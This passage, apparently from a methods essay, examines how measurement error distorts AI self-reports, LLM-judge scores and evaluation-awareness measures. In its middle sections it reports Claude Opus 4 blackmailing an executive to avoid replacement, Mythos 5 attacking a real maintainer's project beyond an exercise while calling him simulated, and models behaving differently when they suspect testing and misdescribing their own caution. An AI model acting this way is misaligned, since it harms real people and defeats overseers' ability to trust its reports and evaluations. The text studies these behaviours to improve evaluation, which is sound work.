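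Suppose the agent's self-ratings contain no information about severity and depend only on how politely it worded its final message, plus some scatter between runs. The judge detects severity, but the polite wording influences its scores in the same way. Let the variance be 4 for severity, 1 for the effect of wording, and 0.5 for the scatter in each rating. The self-ratings then have a variance of 1.5 and the judge's scores a variance of 5.5. The correlation between them is 1 ÷ √(1.5 × 5.5) = 0.35, even though the correlation between the self-ratings and real severity is zero.

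Correcting for unreliability makes this bias worse. Reliability estimated from repeated runs would include the effect of wording in the true value, giving 0.67 for the self-ratings and 0.91 for the judge. Spearman's correction then raises the correlation from 0.35 to 0.45. The correction can only undo shrinkage caused by scatter, and a shared error does not shrink the estimate. Adding more judges would not help either if they all respond to polite wording.

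Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared self-reports with both human and LLM ratings. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. Statistical analysis of the answers produced five scales:

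- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** caution and refusing ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** original, confident and opinionated answers.
- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and offers to continue.

To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to 20 ordinary requests. A panel of three LLM judges scored all of them on the same five qualities, and 151 people scored a sample of 300. He did not let a judge score models from its own company, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues used a judge from the model family under test.

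The table shows correlations across the 25 models. The last column corrects the correlation between self-reports and human ratings for the unreliability of both.

| Scale | Self-report and humans | Self-report and LLM judges | Humans and LLM judges | Self-report and humans, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | −0.18 |
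| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | |

On average, the self-reports barely correlated with human ratings (0.09, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Scatter in the self-reports was not the reason, since scores from the first 15 runs and the last 15 correlated at 0.965 or more on every scale. The human ratings were much noisier, with reliabilities between 0.31 and 0.62, but accurate self-reports could still have correlated with them at 0.55 or more.

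The models' self-descriptions matched others' ratings especially poorly on guardedness, the most safety-relevant of the five, even though people and LLM judges agreed with each other most about which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but human raters placed it 1.92 standard deviations above average. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how they act.

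A shared error seems most likely on the responsiveness scale. Self-reports correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with human ratings, so an evaluator who used only LLM judges would have thought the self-reports were fairly accurate. When all the variables have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation equals the slope, so replacing the human raters with LLM judges makes the estimated relationship about three times as steep.

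### Testing for a single common cause

The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 could also arise because the LLM judges are better than the human raters at measuring the same quality. Contreras checked this by testing whether one common factor, real responsiveness, could explain all three correlations.

Suppose self-reports, judge scores and human ratings correlate with real responsiveness at a, b and c, none of which is negative, and have nothing else in common. Their correlations with one another are then products:

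- self-reports and judges: a × b
- judges and humans: b × c
- self-reports and humans: a × c

Multiplying the first two correlations gives a × b² × c, which is at most a × c because b cannot exceed 1. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings must therefore be at least this product, about 0.32, but the observed value is only 0.18. Noise in the human ratings does not explain the shortfall, because it lowers c, which reduces this product and the observed correlation in the same proportion.

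But 25 models are too few to settle the matter. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.36 to +0.07, so a single common factor remains possible. A simpler test of whether self-reports track the judges more closely than they track the humans gave a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five scales. An earlier version of the analysis had rejected the single factor, but some items were scored in the wrong direction, and fixing them weakened the result. Contreras therefore treats the shared error as suggested, not established.

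If self-reports and judges' ratings share an error, it is not an obvious one. When Contreras controlled for the answers' length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.67. He suspects that models and judges have learned a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. An evaluator could not remove the effect of that idea by adjusting for features that are easy to count.

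The study compares models with one another, using general descriptions of how they behave. It does not test whether a model can tell which of its own transcripts contain the worst violations, as Question B requires. The ranking of the models also depended heavily on the format of the questions. Sixty of the items asked models to choose a response to a short scenario, and the ranking from these items had no relationship with the ranking from the direct statements (average correlation −0.07).

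### Verbosity, the partial exception

Verbosity is the only scale on which the self-reports came close to the human ratings. The correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the highest value the measures' reliability allows. With 25 models, the interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.70), but a second analysis supports the result. Contreras compared the models separately on each of the 20 requests and found a positive correlation on 13 of them, with an average of 0.22 (p = 0.008). The closer match on verbosity may be because unrequested disclaimers and offers are easy to see, and reporting them does little to make a model look bad.

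Even for verbosity, the models' self-ratings barely tracked the length of their answers, correlating at only 0.12 with word count. Human ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.44 and the judges' ratings at 0.87, so the judges were measuring little besides length. That may be why the self-ratings agreed less well with the judges (0.20) than with people (0.40), the reverse of the pattern for responsiveness. Comparing self-ratings with an LLM judge's ratings can therefore overstate their accuracy when the model and the judge make the same mistakes, and understate it when they make different ones.

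## Yes-or-no self-reports and stated beliefs about being tested

Many self-reports are yes-or-no. An evaluator may ask the agent whether it broke any rule, or search its written reasoning for a remark that the job must be a test. If the true value T and the report R are both coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the reporting error u = R − T cannot be classical.

The true value limits which errors are possible. If the agent broke a rule, T is 1 and the error is 0 or −1. If it did not, T is 0 and the error is 0 or +1. So unless every report is right, the average error is lower for true "yes" cases than for true "no" cases. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) makes this point about audits that use people's predicted race in place of their real one, and warns that the usual attenuation formula may not apply.

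### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" cases in which the report is also "yes". Specificity is the share of true "no" cases in which the report is also "no". Suppose the agent admits to a violation in 80% of the jobs where it committed one, and falsely confesses in 10% of the clean jobs. Its sensitivity is 0.8 and its specificity is 0.9. In general,

average report = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × T

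This is the formula for a compressed rating, with d replaced by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. When the report is the outcome, any difference between two groups is multiplied by 0.7. If the new training cuts the share of jobs with a violation from 40% to 20%, the share with a confession falls from 38% to 24%, a drop of 14 points instead of 20.

That calculation assumes the same error rates in both groups. Unequal rates can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose 20% of jobs contain a violation under both trainings and the agent never confesses falsely, but its sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The share of jobs with a confession then drops from 18% to 12%. The company would conclude that the training had prevented a third of the violations, when the training had only made the agent less likely to admit them.

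When violations are rare, a change in specificity distorts the confession rate more than a similar change in sensitivity. Suppose 1% of jobs contain a violation and sensitivity stays at 0.8. If specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the share of jobs with a confession rises from 1.8% to 5.8%, and most of those confessions are false alarms.

When the report is the predictor, the slope is the difference between the average outcome of the "yes" reports and that of the "no" reports. Both groups are mixtures of true "yes" and true "no" cases. If the error does not depend on the outcome once T is fixed,

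estimated difference = true difference × (share of "yes" reports that are true + share of "no" reports that are true − 1)

*Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) credits a 1973 article by Aigner with working out this bias. The factor cannot exceed 1, so errors of this kind never inflate the slope, whereas compression of a numeric rating can. How much the slope shrinks depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. The agent says "yes" in 80% of jobs with a violation and "no" in 90% of jobs without one. If 30% of jobs contain a violation, 77% of the "yes" reports and 91% of the "no" reports are true, and the factor is 0.69. If only 2% do, 14% of the "yes" reports are true and the factor is 0.14. If the same report were used as the outcome, it would preserve 70% of a difference in both cases.

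### The blackmail experiment of 2025

In June 2025, Anthropic published a blackmail experiment on Claude Opus 4, a model that is now several generations old. The experiment shows how hard it is to tell from a model's statements whether it believes it is being tested.

The model played "Alex", an agent that handled a fictional company's email. It read that the company was about to replace it with another system, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Its instructions included a notice that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and should deliberate over which before proceeding. Anthropic ran this scenario 500 times. The model called it real in 21.4% of runs, called it an evaluation in 64.8%, and took no position in 13.8%. The counts below are calculated from these percentages and the published blackmail rates.

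| Statement | Runs | Runs with blackmail | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Real" | 107 | 59 | 55.1% |
| "Evaluation" | 324 | 21 | 6.5% |

The gap is 48.6 points, with a sampling margin of error of about ±10 points. It excludes the 69 runs in which the model took no position. Depending on what the model believed and did in those runs, the gap over all 500 runs could be from 26 to 66 points.

#### If the errors do not depend on the behaviour

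Suppose 90% of the "real" statements and 90% of the "evaluation" statements match what the model believed, and the mistakes are unrelated to whether it went on to blackmail. The factor is then 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and the true gap is 48.6 ÷ 0.8, or about 61 percentage points. The model would have blackmailed in 61% of the runs it believed were real and in less than 1% of those it believed were tests.

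The right figure may not be 90%, but the data set some limits. Under this assumption, runs that the model believed were real must have ended in blackmail at least 55.1% of the time. Only 6.5% of the "evaluation" group ended in blackmail, so such runs can make up at most 12% of that group. The true gap could still be anywhere from 48.6 to 100 points. At the upper end, the model would have blackmailed whenever it believed the scenario was real and never otherwise, and only 55% of its "real" statements would have been true.

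#### If the statement depends on the behaviour

The same table can arise when belief has no effect on blackmail. The model blackmailed in 80 of the 431 runs in which it took a position. If, regardless of what it believes, it says "real" in 59 of those 80 runs and in 48 of the other 351, the blackmail rate is 55.1% in the 107 "real" runs and 6.5% in the 324 "evaluation" runs. In the general formula for a self-rating used as a predictor, the whole slope would then come from cov(u, e).

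This is possible even though the model wrote its statement before it acted. All 500 runs used the same prompt, so they differed only through chance in the model's choice of words, and an early phrase can influence everything that follows. Reasoning that happens to dwell on the threat of replacement could lead the model both to call the scenario real and to resort to blackmail. The statement might also affect the behaviour directly, because once the model has written that the threat is real, it may continue in a way that fits the story.

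Anthropic favours the interpretation that a model's belief about being tested affects its behaviour. If so, Anthropic's tests may underestimate how often models would misbehave in less artificial settings. However, because it has doubts about models' stated reasoning, it adds that "we cannot be sure of any of these conclusions".

Asking the question also changed the behaviour, which is a further reason for caution. Without the notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced replacement, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's. With the notice, it did so in between 16% and 30% of all 500 runs, depending on how many of the 69 undecided runs included blackmail. Anthropic suggests that models may assume a situation is real unless someone raises the issue. That explains part of the drop, but the rate was only 55.1% even in runs where the model called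 the scenario real, so the notice probably did more than separate the runs by what the model believed.

### A model that called its real target simulated

There is evidence from 2026 that a model's statements about reality can change with its behaviour. That July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was running hacking exercises when Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project outside the exercise. The model described the project's maintainer, a real person, as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the attack in a simulator with no internet connection.

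They edited Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work to include 16 clarifications, among them that the maintainer was a real outsider. In 25 runs with these notes, they asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. A judge model rated what Mythos 5 had seen as evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, neutral in 6, and evidence for a link in only 1. The replay was a simulation, which could have made the answers partly reasonable, but Mythos 5 considered that its tools might be returning simulated results in only 9% of runs.

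Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models made about the maintainer, such as treating a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was a planted character. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

This error runs in the opposite direction from the one that could have produced the blackmail table. Mythos 5 was more likely to describe the scenario as "simulated" as it did more harm. If Claude Opus 4's reports had shifted in the same way, it would have described the scenario as an "evaluation" in more of the runs where it blackmailed, and the 48.6-point gap would be too small. The direction may depend on which belief would justify the action. In a hacking exercise, an attack is acceptable only if the target is part of the exercise, whereas blackmail to prevent a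 replacement serves its purpose only if the replacement is real. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the error depends on the behaviour before guessing the sign of the bias.

### Measures of evaluation awareness

Researchers use several measures of whether a model says it is being tested, and these can give very different rates for the same model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For the first, researchers asked a separate copy of the model to read each transcript and classify it as real use or an evaluation. For the other two, monitors read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written during the task. One monitor looked for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for "metagaming",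 which is reasoning about how the work will be overseen or graded.

If T is the transcript's real origin, a measure's sensitivity is the share of evaluations it flags, and its specificity is the share of real conversations it does not flag.

| Measure | Alignment evaluations flagged | Real conversations flagged | Sensitivity + specificity − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 0.94–0.95 |
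| Explicit statement | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% | 0.01–0.27 |
| Metagaming | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% | 0.62–0.76 |

The direct question is excellent at distinguishing tests from real use, while the explicit statement is poor at it. Neither figure shows how well the measure tracks what GPT-5.2 believed while it was working. The copy that answered the direct question could see the whole transcript and was focused on the question, and its reasoning suggested that it relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Which conversations count as false alarms also depends heavily on the definition of T. Many false alarms came from people who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments, so some of these conversations were tests in the ordinary sense.

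The UK AI Security Institute distinguishes between prompted awareness, which a model shows when asked, and unprompted awareness, which it shows without being asked. In 100 simulated hacking scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation in its reasoning in 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such an evaluation. If those answers reported a belief the model had held all along, the unprompted measure would have a sensitivity of about 4%. But the question may have produced the suspicion, so the share of runs in which the model already held the belief could be anywhere between 2% and 45%.

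An unprompted measure also depends on how much of the reasoning the evaluator can read. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in an AI company. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5's rate was zero, but the institute had no access to its reasoning. These rates are a poor basis for comparing GPT-5 with Sonnet 4.5 because the measure's sensitivity differs greatly between them. Even within a single model, *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found more signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning than in the summaries that users normally see.

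A model can also mention testing without believing that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues counted every mention of testing, even a hypothetical one, and report that models often went on to reason confidently as if the situation were real. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, models often said in one part of a transcript that services such as GitHub were real and in another part that they were simulated. A researcher who codes such a transcript as a single yes or no has to decide whether to count the first statement, the last one or the most confident one. Using the last one would be risky for a model like Mythos 5, whose answers changed as it got deeper into the attack.

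*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found hardly any spontaneous statements about being tested when it surveyed open-weight models on scenarios about agentic misalignment, the type of misbehaviour in the blackmail experiment. The few that appeared depended on how plausible the task was, and they disappeared when the researchers removed instructions to reflect from the prompt. Anthropic's notice was also an instruction to reflect.

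### Writing style and system prompts

If an irrelevant feature of the prompt changes both the statement and the behaviour, it links the reporting error to the outcome. Writing style is one such feature. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write 100 pairs of paragraphs, one in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, and the other in the style of an ordinary user. They combined these at random with programming questions and asked several models whether they were being evaluated. The AI-researcher style raised the share of "evaluation" answers by 13 to 27 percentage points in every model and under every system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

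When one system prompt told the models that they were deployed and serving real users, they still answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time. Baek and colleagues take this as a sign of "innate" awareness that the prompt does not switch off. The answers were correct, since the researchers had made up all the prompts. But the experiment included no messages from real users, so it cannot distinguish recognition from false alarms. A model that guessed at random would say "evaluation" half the time.

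A shared cue of this size could create a difference in refusal rates of about 4 points. Suppose half the prompts are in the researchers' style, and the model says "evaluation" for 50% of these and 30% of the others. Suppose also that it refuses 40% of the prompts in the researchers' style and 20% of the others, and that its belief has no effect on refusals. The refusal rate would then be about 4 points higher in runs where the model says "evaluation" than in the rest. That could mislead an evaluator looking for a small effect, but it is far smaller than the 48.6-point difference in the blackmail experiment, where this bias could not have occurred because the prompt never varied.

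Baek and colleagues argue more broadly that some apparent scheming is sycophancy toward safety researchers, where sycophancy is a tendency to give people what they seem to want. After they trained four models on sycophantic answers, all four became better at telling the two styles apart, though for one the change was not statistically significant. This suggests that a model's answer about being tested may partly reflect what it takes the questioner to expect, and an evaluator's question is itself another cue.

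### Recognition without a statement

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so researchers can be wrong when they code silent runs as "unaware", as they tend to do. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often when the context looked like an evaluation. They then regenerated parts of the reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. The difference in behaviour between evaluation and deployment remained, at 7.0 points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen model. A regression on the models' statements could not have detected this difference, because the statements no longer varied. The researchers trained the models to behave this way, so the result shows that silent recognition is possible but doesn't show that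 it is common.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared six open-weight models' statements about being tested with a signal in their activations. A probe of the activations could separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones, but across 1,000 prompts its score had a rank correlation below 0.19 with how clearly the model's output stated that it was in a test. In four of the six models, the highest correlation was no better than that of a random direction in the activations.

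The correlations are low partly because the statements are rare. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs contained no sign of awareness. If a statement appears in 6% of outputs, even a signal that perfectly separated those outputs from the rest would have a rank correlation of only about 0.41 with it. If it appears in 0.2%, the correlation would be about 0.08. The low figures are therefore weaker evidence of a disconnect than they seem. The same researchers found that pushing the activations in the direction of "evaluation" made the models talk about tests more, so the activations and the statements are not independent.

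Even when a model says it is being tested, it can mean different things. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates remarks that the user is testing the model's ability to follow instructions from remarks that the user is testing its boundaries. Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the first kind of remark. Suppose a model complies with 50% of requests when it mentions no test, 70% when it says its ability is being tested, and 35% when it says its boundaries are. If both kinds of remark are coded as "awareness", then awareness appears to raise compliance by 11 points on a set of prompts where three quarters of the remarks concern ability, and to lower it by 6 points where only one quarter do. The apparent effect changes sign even though the model's compliance after each kind of remark is the same on both sets.

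### What randomising realism can and cannot show

An evaluator can measure how a sign of testing affects a model's behaviour without relying on the model's statements. If the evaluator adds the sign to a random half of the runs, the difference in behaviour between the two halves estimates its effect. Errors in the self-report can't bias this estimate because it doesn't use the self-report.

*Value Leakage* ran a comparison of this kind, testing models on its original prompts and on the same prompts with a note saying that they were part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The note made almost all the models mention tests more often and greatly reduced the bias in their answers. The paper infers that hidden awareness of the test was probably not causing the bias, because a model that already knew would not have reacted to the note. That inference holds only if the model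 was already certain it was being tested. The note may also have acted as an instruction to behave well, whether or not it changed what the model believed.

The main limit of randomisation is that it identifies the effect of the cue but not how the cue worked. A cue may also fail to change the belief in many runs, as the "evaluation" answers under Baek and colleagues' deployment prompt suggest. The effect of the cue then understates the effect of the belief.

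Dividing the change in behaviour by the change in stated belief, which treats the cue as an instrument, can fail to correct for this because stated belief may differ from actual belief. Suppose a note raises the share of runs in which the model believes it is in a test from 30% to 70%, and misbehaviour falls from 40% to 20%. If the note affects behaviour only through belief, the effect of believing is −20 ÷ 40, or −50 percentage points. But the evaluator sees only the model's statements. In the following table, the model never falsely claims to be in a test.

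| Sensitivity without and with the note | Share stating "test" | Estimated effect of belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 30% → 70% | −50 points |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 15% → 35% | −100 points |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 15% → 63% | −42 points |

In the second row, the model mentions only half of its suspicions, so the estimate doubles. In the third, the note also makes the model more likely to mention them, so the estimate is too small. Randomly assigning the note does not prevent this error, because the note itself changes the sensitivity. *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018) similarly finds that the estimate may be too large or too small when data misclassify who received a treatment.

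Cues are more informative when they change only one thing. Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by the task, such as a request to weaken a safety measure, from suspicion caused by the environment, such as implausible replies from a tool. They reran tasks from their own staff's real use of a coding agent in their simulator. The models could hardly tell these runs from the originals, and the best model identified the simulated one 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sabotage scenarios in the same simulator still looked like tests. An evaluator who holds the task fixed and varies the environment can at least rule out the request itself as the cause of a difference in behaviour.

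Even a clean experiment may not settle what role belief plays in a model's behaviour. When Järviniemi and colleagues added random selections of their clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, the model's answers improved. After about four clarifications, it usually acknowledged when asked that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. Its belief about the maintainer may have had no influence on what it did, or the answer it gave to a direct question may not have been the belief that guided its next action. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that the answers change while the behaviour stays the same.

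## Finding out which error is present and correcting for it

When the true value is a behaviour, an evaluator can check self-ratings against evidence from outside the model. The most informative check is a validation sample, a subset of cases for which the evaluator also collects a trusted measure of the true value. Suppose the company draws 200 of its 1,000 transcripts at random, 100 from each training version, and three human reviewers score them without seeing the agent's ratings, the training version or the complaints.

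### Regressing the error on the other variables

The company can now calculate the reporting error u for each reviewed job and use it as the outcome of a regression to see what predicts it.

| Predictor of the error | What a non-zero slope implies | What it biases |
|---|---|---|
| True severity | If negative, the ratings are compressed; if positive, they exaggerate differences | Slopes with the rating in either role |
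| Training or job length, with severity held fixed | The agent reports the same conduct differently in different groups | The effect of that variable on the rating |
| Complaints, with severity held fixed | Something affects both the error and the complaints, or one affects the other | The slope of complaints on the rating |

When a 4-point gap in true severity became a 2-point gap in ratings, the slope of the error on true severity would be −0.5. Jobs where the agent skipped its final check had 5 more complaints and ratings 3 points lower than equally severe jobs where it didn't, so the slope of the error on complaints would be −0.6. If all these slopes are zero, the error behaves like random error.

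The company should also regress the error on training alone. The slope is the difference between the two groups' average errors, which is the whole bias in Question A. Adding severity to the regression then shows whether the bias comes from a change in reporting or only from compression.

Noise in the reviewers' scores can look like compression. A score that is too high by chance raises the measured T and lowers the calculated error by the same amount. If the reviewers' noise has a variance of 0.5, the slope of the calculated error on measured severity is −0.5 ÷ 4.5 = −0.11 even when the agent's errors are random. The company can avoid this by regressing the reviewers' scores on the self-ratings, because random noise in an outcome does not bias a slope. That slope is 1 for calibrated ratings and 0.8 for the ratings with random error of variance 1. If the error is unrelated to the other causes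 of complaints, using the rating in place of true severity multiplies the slope for complaints by the same number.

A small validation sample can miss an error that matters, so a statistically insignificant slope is a poor reason to use the raw ratings. If u has a variance of 1, the difference in average errors between two groups of 100 has a standard error of 0.14. A true difference of 0.2 points would be statistically significant in only about 29% of samples, and the company would need to review nearly 800 transcripts to detect it 80% of the time.

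### Tests without trusted scores

An evaluator without reviewers can change something that does not affect the true value and check whether the ratings change. One option is to ask about the same transcripts in several formats. Differences in the size of an effect are hard to interpret because the formats may use different scales. This problem does not arise when the effect changes sign, or when a group of models looks harmful in one format and harmless in another.

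The evaluator can also change the apparent author of a transcript, as Khullar and colleagues did with code patches. The true severity is the same whether the transcript is presented as the agent's own work or someone else's, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels it. If the difference is larger after the new training, the training has changed the agent's leniency towards itself. The evaluator has to use transcripts that the agent wrote, because the ratings in that study did not become worse at separating good patches from bad ones when the patches were by others.

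The company can also have both versions of the agent rate both sets of jobs. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| | Jobs done by the old version | Jobs done by the new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated by the old version | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Rated by the new version | 4.3 | 3.3 | −1.0 |

The self-ratings are 5.0 and 3.3, which suggests an improvement of 1.7 points. But when either version is used as a fixed rater, the improvement is only 1 point, so the other 0.7 comes from milder reporting. This test can miss errors because both versions might respond to the same polite wording in the new transcripts, and a version that rates another's work is not continuing its own conversation.

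High agreement between repeated runs is weak evidence that the ratings are accurate, because an agent that denies every violation gives perfectly consistent answers. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, the study of jobs' exposure to AI, rerunning the same model barely changed the ranking of jobs, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38% depending on the model. Switching to a new version from the same company could change the ratings as much as switching to another company's model.

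Agreement between different models is better evidence. Averaging the nine models' ratings raised the estimated reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, but it cannot remove a bias they all share. Repeating an analysis with each rater is still useful. In the same study, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones after 2022, whichever model did the rating. For job vacancies, after an adjustment for remote work, seven raters gave significant positive estimates and two gave small negative ones.

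### Corrections for random error

Some corrections work without true values if the error is assumed to be random. Spearman's correction is one, and simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) is another common one. To remove attenuation with SIMEX, the evaluator adds increasing amounts of artificial noise to the ratings, records how the slope shrinks, and extends the trend back to estimate the slope for ratings with no noise.

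In the regression of staff minutes on ratings, the true slope is 2 and the error variance is 1, which gives an estimated slope of 1.6. Adding noise with a variance of 1 to the ratings lowers the estimate to 1.33, and a variance of 2 lowers it to 1.14. A quadratic curve through these three points, extended back to zero total error variance, gives a slope of 1.94. This is slightly below 2 because the true relationship between the slope and the error variance is not quadratic.

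SIMEX can handle several noisy predictors at once, but it needs the variance of the noise and makes the estimates worse if the error is not random. In the earlier example where compression and noise cancelled, the uncorrected slope was correct, and correcting for the noise alone would double it to 4.

*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) examines which features of research interview answers predict how much they contribute to a study's findings. GPT-5.4 scored 16,940 answers from 14 research projects on seven features and on their contribution. Clarity did not predict contribution, so the researchers used SIMEX to check whether noise in the scores was hiding an effect. They set the amount of added noise from GPT-5.4's agreement with human raters.

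| Feature | Ordinary coefficient | SIMEX coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a research question | 0.922 | 1.320 |
| Personal meaning | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Spontaneity | 0.093 | 0.002 |
| Relevance to the interviewer's question | 0.081 | 0.040 |
| Understandable out of context | 0.030 | −0.013 |
| Clarity | 0.002 | 0.011 |

Clarity remained insignificant. The coefficient on relevance to a research question rose by 43%, and three of the smaller coefficients lost significance. We would expect this if noise in the main predictor had caused part of its effect to be attributed to the features that correlate with it.

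But the error may not be random. Ivey and colleagues examined 40 cases in which the judge and the human raters disagreed most. Ten were short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the judge scored lower than people did on most features. The judge also scored the outcome, so if it scores short replies too low on both relevance and contribution, the shared error could make the ordinary coefficient too large, and SIMEX would increase it further.

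An evaluator can use a second rating as an instrument instead of estimating the noise. If the random errors in the two ratings are independent, the estimated slope is the second rating's covariance with the minutes divided by its covariance with the first rating, or 8 ÷ 4 = 2 minutes per point. Two runs of one agent rarely meet this condition, because mistakes that recur in both runs inflate the covariance between the ratings.

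If only one of the measures is compressed, the estimate depends on which one serves as the instrument. Suppose a contractor skims each transcript and gives a noisy but uncompressed score, while the agent's rating has a d of 0.5. Using the contractor's score as the instrument for the agent's rating gives 8 ÷ 2 = 4. Using the agent's rating as the instrument for the contractor's score gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2, which is correct because compression halves both covariances and so cancels out of the ratio.

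### Bounds when the error falls as the true value rises

If both ratings are compressed, no choice of instrument gives the right slope, but the true slope may lie between the ordinary estimate and the instrumental-variable estimate. Suppose d is 0.8 for both ratings and each has independent noise with a variance of 1. The ordinary slope is 1.80 minutes per point. With the second rating as an instrument, the slope is 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. The true slope of 2 lies between them.

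The ordinary slope is a valid lower limit only if the agent's errors tend to be higher in jobs with high ratings. Calibrated ratings are the borderline case, and ratings that are more compressed than calibrated ones can violate the condition.

Yes-or-no reports always have errors that are negatively related to the truth, and a second report also improves the lower limit. Suppose 30% of jobs contain a violation, and these jobs lead to 2 more complaints on average. Reports from an agent with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 give an estimated difference of 1.37 complaints. If the company gets two independent reports on each job and keeps only the jobs where they agree, 96% of the "yes" jobs and 98% of the "no" jobs are classified correctly, and the estimate rises to 1.89. The instrument gives an upper limit of 2 ÷ 0.7 = 2.86. None of these limits holds if the error is related to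 the other causes of complaints.

### Correcting yes-or-no reports with known error rates

When a yes-or-no report is the outcome, an evaluator who knows its sensitivity and specificity can recover the true share of "yes" cases:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula, which dates from 1978, to verdicts by LLM judges. In the earlier example, the new training cut the share of jobs with a confession from 38% to 24%. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the corrected shares are 0.28 ÷ 0.7 = 40% and 0.14 ÷ 0.7 = 20%, which match the true shares.

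The company has to estimate the error rates separately for each training. When 20% of jobs contained a violation under both trainings but sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.6, confessions fell from 18% to 12% of jobs. Dividing each figure by its own sensitivity gives 20% both times. Dividing both by the average sensitivity of 0.75 gives 24% and 16%, which still shows an improvement that did not happen.

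The error rates come from a sample, so the interval must include their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues provide a formula with one term each for the share of "yes" reports, the specificity and the sensitivity. Suppose the company reviews 100 of the 500 old jobs and finds 40 violations. The corrected estimate for all 500 is 40%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 100 reviewed jobs alone also give 40%, with a margin of about 10 points. The agent's reports add nothing in this case because their error rates are too high and too uncertain.

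The correction is more useful when violations are more common in the validation sample than in the jobs under study, because it remains valid if the sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference, described below, can become biased in this situation. They also suggest a pilot of about ten violations and ten clean jobs to decide how to divide the remaining reviews. When violations are rare, most of the uncertainty usually comes from the specificity, so most reviews should go to clean jobs.

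If the report is the predictor, the company can use the validation sample to estimate the share of "yes" reports that are true and the share of "no" reports that are true, then divide the estimated difference by the sum of the two shares minus 1. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) show in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* that when labels have few errors and the data set is large, the uncorrected confidence interval has roughly the right width but the wrong centre. Their correction uses the false-positive rate from a validation sample. They applied it to job advertisements that a language model had classified as remote or not, and most of the uncorrected estimates of the link between remote work and wages fell outside the corrected intervals.

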